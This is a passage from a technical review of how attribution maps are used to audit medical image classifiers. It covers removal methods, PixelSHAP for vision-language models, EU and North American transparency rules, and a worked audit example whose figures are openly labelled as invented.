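Papers that introduce a medical classifier often include a few attribution maps. These are more demonstrations than audits, because nobody was looking for faults and the model usually isn't in use.

*Dual-SwinOrd* presents SHAP maps for sample eye photographs from two public datasets. The maps highlight bleeding and other signs of diabetic eye disease, which the paper calls "strong evidence" that the network uses real clinical signs instead of artefacts. But a handful of maps can't rule out that the network relies on an artefact that appears in other photographs. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a benchmark on pneumonia in children, more cautiously treats its SHAP maps as descriptive and draws no conclusion from them about clinical validity.

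*A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* is the comparison of removal methods that comes closest to clinical practice. A pathologist reviewed its maps for vision transformers that detect cancer cells on microscope slides of lymph nodes. ViT Shapley focused most closely on the visible tumour, RISE gave more weight to the background, and attention rollout often highlighted empty areas. The review ranks the maps by plausibility rather than faithfulness.

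An attribution map can mislead even when it highlights the right region. *Mask of Truth* masked parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs and measured how well convolutional networks still performed. It warns that a network may look at the correct region of an eye photograph and still use the wrong feature there. *Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening* tested CT images of the spine in which radiologists had drawn measurement lines on the vertebrae. Covering that area made the predictions worse, but it hid both the lines and the bone underneath, so the test couldn't show which of them the model was using. Patch removal has the same weakness whenever a suspicious cue overlaps real evidence.

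An alternative is to cover the real evidence and see whether a model can still learn the task. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* covered the eardrum in ear photographs with a black ellipse and trained four networks on the result, including two vision transformers. High accuracy on these images would mean that the rest of the photograph is enough to predict the diagnosis. The networks saw the ellipse in training, so it is a familiar input for them. The test shows which shortcuts a dataset offers, but a model trained on whole photographs may not rely on them.

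### What an auditor can do through an interface

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer. This limits how an auditor can remove patches and correct the outputs.

| Access | Removal methods | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Text or top class only | paint, blur or infill | none of those described above |
| All class probabilities | paint, blur or infill | MCal or ReCalX |
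| Weights | also token dropping and attention masking | also fine-tuning a surrogate |

Both corrections in the middle row work on logits, which such an interface doesn't return, but an auditor can use log probabilities instead. A class's log probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. That constant cancels in ReCalX's softmax, and the auditor can fit MCal to the log probabilities directly.

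The interface may also resize or crop each upload before the model processes it. Squares that an auditor painted to fit a 16-pixel grid would then no longer line up with the model's patches. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, such misalignment lowered the accuracy of one large vision transformer.

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, developed a method for the most restrictive case, in which a model answers a question about an image in free text. PixelSHAP works as follows:

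1. Run separate detection and segmentation models to outline the objects in the image.
2. Cover different combinations of objects and ask the model the same question each time.
3. Turn each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model, and measure how similar it is to the original answer.
4. Compute Shapley values, with this similarity as the value function.

The similarity replaces a class probability, but it is a cruder measure. If the model mentions a blank rectangle when an object is covered, its answer changes whether or not the object mattered, so the wording introduces missingness bias. A model that phrases the same answer differently between runs would also add noise to every score.

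Goldshmidt compared three ways to cover an object. The first followed its outline exactly, the second covered its whole bounding box, and the third covered the box but left neighbouring objects visible. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object needed to answer it. The table shows how often that object received the highest score.

| Model | Exact outline | Whole box | Box without neighbours |
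|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the most central object was right 37.5% of the time. The improvement over this baseline was 23 to 30 percentage points for the two commercial models, but only 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama. Goldshmidt incorrectly reports the 23-to-30-point range as holding "across models".

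Covering an object's exact outline leaves a recognisable silhouette, while covering the whole box around it also hides parts of other objects. Covering the whole box changed the answers most for all four models, but it was the least accurate method for three of them. A large change in output is therefore a poor reason to prefer a removal method.

The test can't establish that the scores are faithful, because GPT-4o chose the object that *should* matter. If a model is asked what a man is throwing and guesses "a frisbee" from his pose, a faithful method would give the man the highest score, but the test would count that as an error. Goldshmidt suggests using PixelSHAP to verify that models for driving or medical diagnosis don't rely on spurious cues. The evidence for driving is an illustration with a simulated car crash, which falls well short of an audit.

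An auditor who works through an interface also has to trust that the model behaves the same way on perturbed inputs as on unperturbed ones. If it doesn't, any audit based on explanations can be misleading.

### What the rules require

The provisions on explanation in the EU's AI Act don't name an attribution method or a test for one. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system should be able to interpret its output correctly, but the article mentions available interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role, and a heat map alone would hardly provide one.

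The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles* in 2024. It encourages manufacturers to share information about how a device reaches its results when they have it, but doesn't prescribe a method. A manufacturer could follow these principles with an attribution map made by covering parts of an image with black squares, and never report how the model reacts to the squares themselves. Whether an attribution deserves any trust therefore depends on what the auditor chooses to record.

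### A worked audit record

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a ViT-B/16 relies on chest drains when it predicts a collapsed lung. An auditor has the model's weights and 200 X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain. The auditor checks accuracy on a separate set of X-rays with and without collapsed lungs, and the model is 92% accurate. These numbers are invented.

| Entry | First method | Second method |
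|---|---|---|
| Removal method | token dropping | infill |
| Replacement value | none | generated lung tissue |
| Patches removed, on average | 6 of 196 (3%) | 6 of 196 (3%) |
| Accuracy with 6 random patches removed | 91% | 91% |
| Average probability on the whole image | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average probability without the drain | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Average probability without 6 nearby lung patches | 0.87 | 0.88 |
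| Images in which removing the drain costs over 0.20 | 160 | 150 |

The accuracy row shows that the model remains accurate with this many patches removed. Removing the drain also removes some lung, which is the same kind of problem as in the spine study. The row for nearby lung patches estimates the effect of losing that lung, and subtracting it leaves a fall of 0.32 for token dropping and 0.26 for infill.

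The two methods should have different weaknesses, because otherwise their agreement is weak evidence. Dropping tokens leaves a gap in the shape of the drain. Infill avoids that gap but might recreate the drain, so the auditor has to inspect the filled images. Covering patches with black and covering them with grey would be a poor pair of methods because both add hard-edged squares.

Suppose that, out of 200 X-rays, both methods flag the same 140 and neither flags another 30. They then agree on 170, or 85%. Since the first method flags 80% of the X-rays and the second flags 75%, we would expect 65% agreement by chance (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25). Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57. This moderate agreement is enough to support a statement about the average X-ray, but not a claim about one patient.

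The auditor would be unwise to also use a Shapley map of all 196 patches here. The model's accuracy falls to 61% when 98 random patches are dropped, and half the weight in a Shapley value falls on images with at least that many patches missing. Some of that accuracy loss is legitimate, but the record doesn't show how much.

Finally, the auditor pastes a drain into 100 X-rays of healthy lungs, and 12 predictions switch to "collapsed lung". This model is neither normal nor spurious by Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds. It seems to use the drain as supporting evidence, but the drain alone is seldom enough for it to predict a collapsed lung.

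If infill had lowered the probability only to 0.88, the two methods would have given conflicting results, and averaging them would have hidden the conflict. The auditor could then test the model on unaltered X-rays of patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. If the model often predicted a collapsed lung for these patients, but seldom did so for similar patients without a drain, that would suggest it relies on the drain.
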